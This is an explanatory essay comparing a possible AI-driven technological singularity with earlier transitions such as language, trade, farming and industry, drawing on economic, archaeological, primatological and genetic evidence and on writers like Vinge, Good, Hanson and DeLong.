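# Historical analogies for a technological singularity: language, trade, domestication, writing, steam and computers compared

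## What is a technological singularity, and why look for earlier ones?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast, or so deeply, that past experience no longer helps people predict what comes next. Writers who expect one usually think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it, and they often use history to support their case. People have already remade human life by learning to speak, trading, raising plants and animals, writing, burning coal to drive machines, and building computers. Some authors see a pattern that will probably continue, others see a reason to distrust such forecasts, and a few hold that the singularity has already happened.

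"Singularity" has at least three meanings in this debate, and an event can be a good precedent under one meaning and no precedent under another.

### Three meanings of the word

The oldest meaning of the term is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so its behaviour further away gives no hint of what happens there. Von Neumann's main interest after science was history, and Ulam thought he used his knowledge of the past to make forecasts by a kind of "analytic continuation", the method mathematicians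 use to extend a function beyond the region where they first defined it. That method breaks down at an essential singularity. According to Ulam, most of von Neumann's forecasts about the Second World War came true, but the calamity he expected almost immediately afterwards did not happen.

*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) attributes the horizon to technology creating intelligence greater than the human kind. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre that this would happen, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It might come through computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He called the event a singularity because it is a point where "our old models must be discarded". He thought von Neumann had in mind only ordinary progress, which Vinge expected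 to produce a glut of technical riches but nothing stranger without superhuman minds.

Vinge himself compared the coming change in scale to the rise of human life on Earth. An animal species can solve new problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try out each solution in the world. Humans can run a "what if" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from humans as radically as humans differ from other animals. He had only analogies for what would follow the event, and he again pointed to the rise of humankind. This is awkward for him, because if earlier experience really stops being a guide, the rise of humankind cannot be used to predict what the new era will be like. It can still support the claim that so large a break is possible and suggest what would cause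 one.

A second meaning, the intelligence explosion, comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. This process, in which a system improves the abilities it uses to make its next improvements, is generally called recursive self-improvement. Good thought that people would probably build the first such machine before 2000, and that it would be the last invention they needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building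 one early.

The term now covers several mechanisms. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes them by what AI must improve to keep progress accelerating: software alone, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays (the time it takes to train a new model), and the chip production loop has the longest, because it requires building factories. A precedent for any of these would have to be a case in which people became better at thinking or inventing and used that gain to improve further.

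The economist Robin Hanson uses "singularity" to mean a sudden, measurable rise in the rate of economic growth. *Economics of the singularity* (Hanson, 2008), published in IEEE Spectrum, counted the arrivals of farming and industry as singularities because, by his estimates, output doubled about every 900 years among farmers and doubles about every 15 years today. Machines that did most important mental work as well as people would be enough to cause another, he argued, because firms could make new workers far faster than parents can raise them. This would not require an intelligence explosion, which he found interesting but did not expect soon.

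In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky named three schools of thought about the singularity. Two are Vinge's horizon and Good's explosion. The third, which he called accelerating change, holds that technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict roughly when a given invention will arrive. Yudkowsky judged that the modest versions of the three views support one another but the strong versions conflict. For example, extending the past improvement of computer chips to the year 2099 assumes that the world after superhuman AI is predictable, which contradicts Vinge, and that smarter designers would not quicken the pace, which contradicts Good. Hanson describes long stretches of steady growth with rare jumps between them, which supports a different forecast from the smooth curve of accelerating change.

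Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was now in the singularity. He could have been right in Good's sense but wrong in Hanson's, because no comparable jump in world growth had appeared.

### Some terms for growth

World product is the value of everything the world produces in a year. Nobody measured it for most of human history, so scholars estimate early figures from population. Hanson relied on population alone for the age of hunting and gathering.

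Estimating output from population requires an assumption about how early economies worked. In a Malthusian economy, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, extra output mostly goes to supporting more people. A better crop feeds more children, the population rises, and income per person falls back to about where it was. If early economies worked this way, population and output rose together, so population can be used to estimate output. If people in some periods became richer as well as more numerous, the estimate will miss part of the growth.

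The doubling time of a quantity is how long it takes to double. Under exponential growth, which is growth at a constant percentage rate, the doubling time stays the same. An economy that grows at about 7 per cent a year doubles every ten years, so an output of 100 reaches 200 after ten years, 400 after twenty and 800 after thirty.

Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with size. Suppose a second economy also starts at 100 but grows at only 5 per cent a year at first, with its growth rate rising in proportion to its output. It needs ten years to reach 200. By then it is growing at 10 per cent a year, so it needs only five more years to reach 400, then two and a half to reach 800. The sum 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … never exceeds 20. Output after *t* years is 2,000 / (20 − *t*), which becomes infinite at year 20, when the first economy has only reached 400. No real economy can produce an infinite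 amount, so the formula must stop working by year 20. That year is a singularity in the mathematical sense, but it may not correspond to any event in the real world.

A general-purpose technology is one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) gives steam engines, electricity and computers as examples, and lists seven or eight such technologies since 1770. That makes them much more common than changes in the growth rate on Hanson's scale.

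### Four lists of earlier singularities

Several authors have listed past singularities, and their lists barely agree. Hanson lists the growth of animal brains, then hunting, farming and industry, with the early expansion of the universe as an even more speculative first entry.

The economic historian Brad DeLong (2015), in *Today's economic history*, wrote of a language singularity, an agriculture singularity and a writing singularity, "and perhaps now a fourth". He was commenting on a passage in the *Iliad* in which a king sends a man abroad with a folded tablet bearing a written request that his host have him killed. DeLong suggested that writing was still unnatural to Homer's audience.

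The shortest list, in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* by the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010), names only the long nineteenth century. The fourth list comes from William Benzon and David Hays, who studied long-term cultural change. *Redefining the Coming Singularity* (Benzon, 2017) summarises a theory they published in 1990. They held that human thought has passed through four ranks, each dependent on a medium that lets ordinary educated people, not only a few geniuses, think in the new way.

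| Author | Earlier changes | What makes a change count |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Animal brains, hunting, farming, industry | The growth rate jumps |
| DeLong | Language, agriculture, writing, perhaps a fourth now | Human life changes beyond recognition |
| Shalizi | The long nineteenth century, over by the end of 1918 | Technology transforms society and defeats long-range prediction |
| Benzon and Hays | Speech (about 50,000 years ago), writing (5,000), calculation (500), computing (50) | People gain a way of thinking that their predecessors could not imagine |

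The lists differ mainly because they use different definitions of "singularity". Writing is the clearest case. Hanson groups it with fire, computers and plastics, as famous innovations that arrived within an era and did not change its basic growth rate. DeLong includes it because he asks what people regard as natural to human beings. Benzon and Hays include it because it allowed people to examine their own concepts, as Aristotle did. Farming is the best documented of the early changes on Hanson's list, but it is not on Benzon's because it is not a medium of thought. Trade is on none of the four lists, although it could fit Hanson's explanation of why growth speeds up, which is that a larger economy lets its members try out more innovations.

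DeLong has used two of the lists himself. In Equitable Growth's *As Cosma Shalizi Says, “The Singularity Is in Our Past”*, he sided with Shalizi on economic grounds, and his own list of three appears further down the same page. He wrote that before 1800 an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning, whereas since about 1750 economic change has driven the rest of history. There is one break in the record if we look at how fast production changed, but several if we look at how far human life has moved from that of small bands with stone tools.

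A list can also suggest a pattern that its evidence is too rough to support. Each of Benzon's dates is about a tenth as long ago as the one before, and he notes the absurd consequence that the next rank should have begun to emerge about five years before he wrote. He doesn't believe this, because people need time to develop a new system of thought, however fast their tools are. The dates were also meant to be right only to the nearest factor of ten.

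Benzon then uses his history to argue against the idea of superintelligence. He says a machine that did Aristotle's physics extremely fast would not arrive at Newton's that way, because Newton's physics uses different concepts, which speed does not supply. Vinge had drawn the opposite lesson from the rise of humans, whose advantage he attributed entirely to faster simulation. Both start from earlier changes in thinking but disagree about what caused them.

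### Precedents as a unit of measurement

Discussions of AI now use a term defined by historical analogy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wanted a term that did not depend on whether a machine thinks like a person.

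Karnofsky knew that "comparable" left much to judgement, so he added a second definition with three alternatives. An AI system would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do to develop a technology that then drives such a transition. It would also qualify if, unaided and at similar cost, it could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs or wages in 2016. The third alternative covers technologies that consist mainly of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, if they became the main driver of the transition. Karnofsky granted that neither definition strictly implies the other.

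Readers tend to underestimate the size of the change meant by "transformative AI". Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, blamed popular talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something far smaller. He charted six measures of human power and well-being over recorded history, and the change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. He could not chart the agricultural revolution, the definition's other point of comparison, because most of farming's spread came before recorded history.

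Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone objected that it was still unclear what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would be, and proposed three levels of change. A technology can transform a single important domain, as nuclear weapons transformed war without having broad economic uses. It can transform daily life and work across many sectors, as electricity did. Or it can belong with farming and industry, which they call production revolutions. At every level, they require the change to be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. The distinction is useful because calling AI "the new electricity" is a much smaller claim than calling it "the new industrial revolution".

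The precedents can also help define how large a change must be to count as a singularity. In a debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined a firm whose costs fell so low that it could enter and dominate most industries, and asked what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance of doing so. Yudkowsky replied that the firm would have to be doing something comparable to the inventions on Hanson's own list, such as animal brains. This standard is not evidence that AI will meet it.

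### What a precedent must supply

Earlier transitions of similar scale are a fair answer to someone who says another cannot happen, but they are a weak guide to timing. Karnofsky observed that two epochal transitions fall within roughly the last 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, and concluded that it would be a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented or impossible. Two events in 10,000 years is one every 5,000 years, or a chance of about 0.4 per cent in any twenty-year period. One event in 300 years gives nearly 7 per cent. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 per cent or more, relying mainly on long discussions with AI researchers about recent progress in their field.

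We would have a stronger reason to expect AI to speed up growth if farming and industry had both done so through the same identifiable cause, and AI would supply more of it. Historians could then check whether that cause is the right one. Karnofsky suggested human intelligence. Both revolutions seem to have come largely from new technologies and ideas, which people developed by applying their intelligence, and AI could add to that intelligence. But people also applied their intelligence to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and neither changed the nature of civilisation as farming had. The cause is too broad to explain why only two inventions out of so many had such an effect. Vinge's candidate, the speed at which a mind can try out ideas, is more specific, but his precedent for it is the origin of the human species, which is a single case and lies outside economic history.

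Hanson estimates the size of the next jump from the earlier ones, but he draws its cause from economic theory. He argues that machines could replace skilled human labour and that firms could then copy those machines cheaply. He does not base this cause on the industrial revolution, and admits that economists do not know precisely how or why it arose. He also describes skilled labour as the one factor of production that has stayed critically scarce throughout human history. If so, neither farming nor industry ended that shortage, and the mechanism he proposes for the next singularity is not one that the earlier two had in common.

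## Was language the first such change?

Vinge's comparison of the singularity with the rise of humankind is part of a wider argument about humans and other apes. Human and chimpanzee genomes differ by only 1 to 5 per cent, and the human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Yet *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* puts the human population at around 7 billion and the chimpanzee population at under 300,000. The survival of those chimpanzees now depends largely on what people decide. If a modest biological change could lead to such a difference in power, a further step in intelligence, this time in machines, might matter as much. Language is the obvious candidate for the cause of that difference, so it often comes first in lists of past singularities.

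*Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008), part of Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson, presents the argument as a dialogue between two observers who have watched the universe up to the appearance of humans but have never seen an intelligence. Believer predicts that many brains, building on one another's work, will design complex machines within centuries. Skeptic replies that natural selection needs millions of years to produce such machines, and that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without designing any. Skeptic's points are all sensible, but his conclusion is completely wrong. Even Believer is too cautious, since his boldest forecast is that a billion years from now, brains might design a machine with a thousand parts in a decade.

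In the most important exchange, Skeptic says that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genome with hominids, so they should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. Believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than anything it can offer in return is worth, and that improvement will accumulate in the ideas, not in the brains. When Skeptic asks why such a small difference in brains should matter so much, Believer can only guess that learning compounds during childhood, that thinking has a threshold, or that slightly better abstraction lets a mind search much faster.

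In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that this was a surface analogy and said that if it proved anything, the debate would have ended. He wanted to stop readers from dismissing an idea because it sounded absurd, and the dialogue works well for that. One commenter pointed out that early humans' improvements in brain design could not spread to chimpanzees, but inventions spread among humans by imitation and conversation, which limits the lead of whoever has them first. Yudkowsky replied that people could not simply adopt an AI's improved mental machinery. The analogy doesn't show who is right about AI, because that depends on how easily AI's improvements would spread.

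### Brainpower or culture?

Some researchers attribute human success to cumulative culture and doubt that individual brainpower explains it at all. Cumulative culture is knowledge that people pass on and add to, so later generations can do things that no individual could have worked out alone. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made this case in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* contrasts his view with traditional explanations based on individual intelligence, imagination and creativity.

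DeLong (2026), in *Anthology Super-Intelligence*, illustrates the point with a television programme that leaves two people naked in a wilderness with one tool each. Melissa Miller, a survival expert, and her partner, a former US Army Ranger, had a knife and a fishing line in the Ecuadorian Amazon but could not get enough food. In 21 days, Miller lost 17 pounds and her partner lost 32. This is an anecdote, but it illustrates the cultural account's prediction that clever people do badly where they lack local knowledge. DeLong concludes that human intelligence came out of cooperation rather than preceding it.

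DeLong develops the idea in a lecture, *Theories of Economic History III* (2026), where he calls humans in groups an "Anthology Intelligence". His earliest example is a lakeside camp at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, in the Jordan valley, about 700,000 years ago. The people there, late *Homo erectus* with brains perhaps two-thirds the size of ours, levered basalt blocks out of the ground miles away, made tools in one area and kept fires in another, and ate a wide range of fish, nuts and plants. DeLong thinks the camp used more knowledge than one person could hold, and did so without what we would call language. If so, culture and the division of labour came before language, which sped up an existing process.

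### How language helps knowledge accumulate

The simplest effect of language is to improve the copying of skills. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction *p* of its parents' skills and adds *k* new ones. The stock of skills will settle at *k* / (1 − *p*). A group that keeps 90 per cent and adds one skill per generation ends up with 10 skills, while an equally inventive group that keeps 99 per cent ends up with 100. Growth then stops unless what people already know helps them copy better or invent more.

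Language can improve copying because a learner who only watches may not know which movements matter. A teacher who can talk can name the step that went wrong and explain why. Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, tested this with 184 adults, who passed on simple stone toolmaking along chains of learners by five different methods. Across six measures, teaching improved the results and language improved them further, but imitation did not help. The researchers suggested that poor transmission was one reason the earliest widespread style of stone tools, the Oldowan, barely changed for some 700,000 years.

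The experiment is weaker evidence for speech than for teaching. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* notes that the experiment included only six to eight tutor-to-apprentice trials for each method. In that paper's own experiment, learners taught by speech alone did worse than those taught by gestures alone. This isn't surprising, since toolmaking is manual work, and speech may have been more useful for other tasks.

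One such use is coordination. DeLong stresses gossip because it soon spreads what any one member of a band knows to almost everyone else. People can then specialise, since each can draw on what others know. Another use is talking about things that are not present. A child who has never seen a drought can learn which roots kept her grandparents alive in one, and a band can discuss a hunt that has not happened yet. People could not learn these things by watching. This depends on the structure of language, which lets speakers combine a limited stock of words into any number of new messages.

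Culture may also have created the need for language. *The origins of language in teaching* discusses why early humans came to learn their signals when other primates are born with most of theirs. Climate change is a poor explanation because it is slow and should have affected other primates too. Changes in tools and ways of finding food are a better explanation because human ancestors made those changes themselves. More culture would then have favoured better communication, which would have allowed more culture. This loop is the closest parallel to recursive self-improvement in the history of language, but part of it depended on genetic evolution and so took many generations.

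### Children, apes and a puzzle box

If humans are simply more intelligent, young children should beat apes at every kind of task. If the human advantage is cultural, children should be better mainly at learning from others and communicating with them. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this by giving the same physical and social tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks concerned space, quantities and causes. The social tasks covered communication, learning from a demonstration, and working out what someone intends or is looking at.

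| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration (one of the social scales) | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall. Chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to fetch a reward (74 per cent against 23), and children were better at working out from a noise or a shape where a reward was hidden. On the social tasks the children were far ahead. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that correlations between the tasks revealed no factor of general intelligence, and conclude that humans differ from apes in more than brainpower.

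The evidence favours the cultural account, but it has gaps. About two-thirds of the children's lead on the social tasks comes from learning from a demonstration, which Herrmann and colleagues measured with only three trials per participant. Humans also designed and ran the tests, although the researchers cite earlier studies in which this made no significant difference. They concede that the human speciality could be understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. The chimpanzees averaged ten years old, so toddlers who only match them on physical tasks may still grow into adults with far greater general ability. Herrmann and colleagues expect that too, but they attribute most of it to what children absorb from their culture. The children had also been talking for about a year, which makes it hard to separate the effect of language from that of other social skills.

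Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) came closer to testing accumulation itself in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*. They built a puzzle box with three stages, each depending on the one before. Sliding a door released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The apes and monkeys worked for carrot, apple and grapes, and the children for stickers.

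One of 33 chimpanzees, tested in four groups for 30 hours each, reached the third stage. None of the capuchin monkeys reached it in 53 hours. Of 35 children aged three and four, 15 reached it in two and a half hours. The children told one another what to do, copied one another, and gave away 215 of their rewards. There were 23 clear cases of teaching, all among the children and all using words. Every child who reached the last stage had taken part in teaching, copying or sharing rewards, at least as a recipient or imitator, and the children who received more instruction tended to get further. In a second experiment, chimpanzees did little better when a trained member of their group showed them the solution.

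Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity made the difference, but they did not test children alone. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* did, and found that children could reach the last stage without any social support. Since one child could invent the solution, the box did not fully test cumulative culture. The result also supports the brainpower account, because single children could do what whole groups of chimpanzees mostly could not. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner added that the children might have been less easy-going if they had been working for candy. She accepted that humans are much better at cumulative culture, but did not think Dean's study showed that chimpanzees have none.

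The two accounts overlap, since Yudkowsky's Believer also expects most of what accumulates to be ideas, but they have different implications for AI. If brainpower was decisive, one machine that thinks better than people could repeat the human breakthrough. If culture was decisive, it matters more how many such machines there are, how well they learn from one another, and how much they inherit.

### Did it happen suddenly?

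A singularity is supposed to be abrupt. In the "human revolution" model, modern behaviour appeared across the Old World about 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, perhaps because the brain had changed and language had begun. Benzon and Hays placed the arrival of speech at roughly the same time. But anatomically modern people had already existed for more than 50,000 years by then, so the model has to include some later change to explain the delay.

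*The revolution that wasn't* (McBrearty and Brooks, 2000) argued that archaeologists had mistaken a European pattern for a universal human one. It documented blades, bone tools, specialised hunting, fishing, long-distance trade, pigment and decoration in Africa tens of thousands of years before the supposed revolution. These appeared at sites far apart in space and time, which suggests that people assembled modern behaviour gradually in Africa and later took it elsewhere. The paper traced the first signs of this behaviour to between 250,000 and 300,000 years ago.

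Defenders of a late revolution can accept an African origin and still question the early finds. One of them, quoted in a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, would accept art older than 50,000 years only if archaeologists found many highly patterned objects in deep, sealed layers. This standard is a reasonable precaution against accidental scratches and misdated objects, but it also makes a gradual beginning hard to detect, because a practice that is just starting leaves few objects.

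Genetics offers another way to date language. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, combined 15 studies of when the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa separated from the ancestors of everyone else. They put this first split at about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000. All the descendants on both sides have full language, so the capacity for it was probably there before the split. Symbolic behaviour, such as engraving ochre and wearing shell beads, became routine only about 100,000 years ago. The researchers think language triggered this behaviour, but their dates leave a gap of some 35,000 years between the two, about three times as long as people have farmed.

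Their date is also only a latest possible date. Bellmann, Witt and Hoeschele (2026) applied the same bound to music in *Musical capacity was present in Homo sapiens 135 thousand years ago*. The bound would apply equally to any inherited ability that all living people share, however old. It could even be too early if people kept interbreeding after the split, because a later genetic change could then have spread between the groups.

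More recent genetic work favours an older and slower process. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* (Casten, Koomar and colleagues, 2026) studied stretches of DNA that changed quickly between human ancestors' split from those of chimpanzees, about 6 million years ago, and their split from Neanderthals, about 600,000 years ago. These stretches make up less than 0.1 per cent of the genome. In 350 children, variants in them explained about 4 per cent of the differences in how well the children repeated sentences, roughly as much as variants in the rest of the genome. The variants in these stretches had no detectable link with nonverbal intelligence. Tests in much larger groups also found links with verbal ability, though many of the effects were small. A small amount of DNA can thus matter a good deal for language without raising general intelligence.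 However, differences between living children cannot show when anyone first spoke. *The emergence of genetic variants linked to brain and cognitive traits* also found two long periods of change, one from about 2.9 million to 300,000 years ago and one since then.

The effects of language were also slow. DeLong estimates that 70,000 years ago there were perhaps 400,000 humans and close relatives who contributed to our genes, compared with about 2 million other great apes. An observer would not have expected humans to dominate the planet. DeLong suspects that full language gave an advantage to a group of about 5,000 people who account for most of our ancestry, though he says we will probably never know. If Miyagawa and colleagues are right, many of that group's neighbours could already talk too, so language is a poor explanation for the group's success.

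DeLong also estimates how fast technology improved between then and 3000 BC. He adds half the growth rate of population to the growth rate of income per person, assuming that resources matter half as much as ideas. In his figures, population rises from 5,000 to 45 million, while income falls from $1,600 to $1,200 a year because farmers lived worse than foragers. Technology then improved by about 0.6 per cent per century, doubling roughly every 11,000 years. Even this rate may be too high, because the starting figure of 5,000 counts only ancestors and leaves out the other people alive at the time. Starting from 400,000 gives about 0.3 per cent per century. All of these inputs are guesses, but neither rate is anything like an explosion. DeLong's figures can't show how much language raised the rate, because no comparable estimate exists for the period before language.

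### A new channel of inheritance

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave a different reason for treating language as exceptional. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), they argued that life became more complex through a few changes in how living things store and transmit information. Most animal traditions can pass on only a few distinct states, which they called limited heredity. Genes have unlimited heredity because their units combine into an indefinitely large number of messages, and language gave culture the same property. Szathmáry later revised their list of these changes. Intellect Interviews' *Eörs Szathmáry* gives the new list: protocells, the genetic code, complex cells, plastids (the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis), multicellular organisms, insect-like societies with specialised breeders, and human societies with language.

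Jablonka and Lamb (2006), in *Evolution of information in major transitions*, object that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry attribute too much to changes in genes. They argue that forms of inheritance not based on DNA sequences were crucial in all eight transitions on the original list. On this view, language was not the first form of inheritance outside the genes, though it was far more powerful than the earlier ones.

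The best case for comparing AI with language is that both speed up the spread of knowledge. Language let people pass on a useful discovery without waiting for genes to change, and software can pass on a skill without waiting for each learner to practise it. If language had its effects because it transmitted knowledge quickly and accurately, a faster and more accurate channel could have large effects too.

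We cannot forecast the next transition from the list of past ones. *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* points out that the list mixes two kinds of event. In some, such as the origin of multicellular organisms, separate individuals combined into a new kind of individual. The genetic code and language changed how information passes between individuals without creating a new kind of individual. The closest precedent for language is therefore the genetic code, which is more than three billion years old. Two events so far apart, one of them without an agreed date, are not enough to predict when a third will occur or how quickly it would raise economic growth.

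## What did trade make possible?

Language spreads knowledge among people who talk to one another. Trade can also spread it between groups that seldom meet, because anyone who receives a better tool can use it and perhaps copy it. Unlike writing or the steam engine, trade has no inventor. Nobody knows when it began, so we can't compare growth before and after it and have to compare groups that had more contact with others and groups that had less.

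Trade could speed up growth by letting people specialise and by carrying innovations from one group to another. Adam Smith argued that the size of the market limits specialisation. If a full-time basket maker produces 500 baskets a year, a village that wears out 50 a year cannot keep her busy, but ten such villages joined by a good path can. She then improves with practice and has reason to make tools that only a basket maker would use.

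If market size matters this much, cheaper transport should have large effects. *The Singularity is Here* argues that cheaper transport caused a singularity that started in Western Europe at the end of the sixteenth century. The essay uses "singularity" to mean a dramatic and irreversible change. Horses replaced oxen and doubled the speed of a wagon, and railways later moved goods in bulk. Cheaper transport increased trade, trade encouraged innovation, and innovation made transport cheaper again.

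The essay cites an estimate by the writer Nick Szabo that halving the cost of land transport multiplies the potential value of a trade network by sixteen. One way to reach that figure is to assume that traders can then go twice as far, and so cover four times the area. A network with four times as many places has about sixteen times as many pairs that could trade. Szabo considers sixteen too high for most real networks. The essay also cites a study of American highways, in which cutting the distance between two trading partners by 1 per cent raised their trade by 1.4 per cent. If that ratio held for large cuts, halving the distance would multiply their trade by about 2.6. This second estimate leaves out new partners who come within reach, but unlike Szabo's, it is extrapolated from observed trade.

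The essay's dates are a bigger problem, because its own figures show no lasting rise in world income per person before 1800, two centuries after the supposed start. Cheaper transport may have helped prepare for the later growth, but such a long delay suggests that something else was also needed.

### Hanson's history of sharing

In *A History Of Foom*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson makes a broader claim about how innovations spread ("foom" is slang for a sudden, runaway rise in ability). He returns to three of his growth jumps, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry. Many things changed at once in each case, and he tries to identify the change that made the others possible.

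For early humans, he chooses cumulative culture, which he attributes to reliable copying. Language, cooking and friendly relations with neighbouring bands helped, but he thinks they may not have been essential.

For farming, he chooses long-range trade routes, along which domesticated seeds and animals could travel. A farmer who obtains a better variety of wheat gets much of the improvement in the seed itself, which is useful in many places, whereas a forager has to learn a neighbour's technique in detail.

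In his account, industry also began with farmers. Amateur scientists among them ran small trials to see what grew best and shared the results, through journals and meetings, with people who farmed similar land elsewhere. These networks of specialists spread improvements faster than the trade in seeds and animals had. The networks worked even better for machines, which depend less on local conditions and can be used by people who don't understand them.

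Hanson concludes that anyone trying to predict the next rise in growth should look for better ways to share innovations. His main candidate is whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular person's brain, because copying a trained mind would avoid training another. Better sharing gives him a common cause for past and future jumps in growth, which his 2008 article on the economics of the singularity lacked.

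But he says both that trade routes caused farmers' growth and that farming made the routes possible, because farmers stay where traders can find them, live closer together and can use heavy equipment. Trade could therefore have sped up growth that farming had started. Writing and computers are also a problem for his theory, because both greatly improved the sharing of innovations, yet he lists them among the inventions that did not change their era's growth rate. The theory explains the known jumps in growth, but it cannot predict another without a way to tell in advance which improvements in sharing are large enough to cause one.

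### Obsidian from far away

If trade routes caused farming's growth, earlier trade should have been too limited to have the same effect. The oldest possible evidence of trade comes from the Olorgesailie Basin in southern Kenya. *Long-distance stone transport and pigment use in the earliest Middle Stone Age* (Brooks et al., 2018) describes sites there from about 295,000 to 320,000 years ago, where people made stone points, collected red pigment and used stone from at least 25 to 50 kilometres away. Science News' *Ancient climate shifts may have sparked human ingenuity and networking* (2018) reports that at one site, 42 per cent of more than 3,400 artefacts were obsidian, a volcanic glass that takes a very sharp edge. Nobody knows whether *Homo sapiens* or a close relative made the artefacts, because the sites contain no human fossils.

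Smithsonian Magazine's *Colored Pigments and Complex Tools Suggest Humans Were Trading 100,000 Years Earlier* presented the find as evidence of trade. However, the toolmakers could have walked to the obsidian source themselves in a few days. Brooks told The Columbian that people who took obsidian from another group's land without permission would not have lasted long. That is a good reason to infer contact between groups, but permission to collect stone is not exchange. If this was trade, it went on for almost 300,000 years before anyone farmed. Hanson could reply that trading obsidian spreads much less know-how than trading seed.

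### What did isolation do to Tasmania?

Tasmania is a test of the opposite case, in which a group lost contact with others. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and multipronged fishing spears.

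Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that the Tasmanians had once had a richer technology and lost part of it because too few people were learning from one another. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, typically by an amount *α*, but their results vary by an amount *β*, and a lucky few do better than the person they copied. The next generation can then copy the best of those. With *N* people in the pool of learners, average skill changes in each generation by

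Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Skill rises only if *N* is greater than *e* to the power (*α*/*β* − 0.577). A skill for which *α* is eight times *β* needs about 1,700 learners, while an easier one, with a ratio of seven, needs about 600. If isolation cuts the pool from 4,000 to 1,000, people gradually lose the harder skill but go on improving the easier one. Henrich put Tasmania's pool at 800 to 1,000, after leaving out children and allowing for men and women learning different skills.

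The formula also implies that each doubling of the pool adds the same amount. Two isolated groups of 500 learners gain as much from joining up as two groups of a million. The model is therefore better at explaining why isolation hurts small groups than at explaining how trade could transform an already large economy.

Henrich's evidence of loss includes a Tasmanian cave where stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago and by fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago the bone tools had disappeared. He rejected climate as the explanation by pointing to Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, where foragers in an equally harsh place made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. These foragers were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had stayed in touch with larger groups to the north.

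In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) replied that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians wove baskets and built seaworthy bark canoes, which are both harder to make, so a model in which the hardest skills disappear first does not fit the evidence. Vaesen and colleagues also objected that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. In the paper's simulations, population size had no effect when children learned only from their parents.

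*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, answers the objection to the model by explaining that people need to copy the most skilled only some of the time. Learning from parents slows the change but does not alter the critical number of learners. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, however, and said little depended on it.

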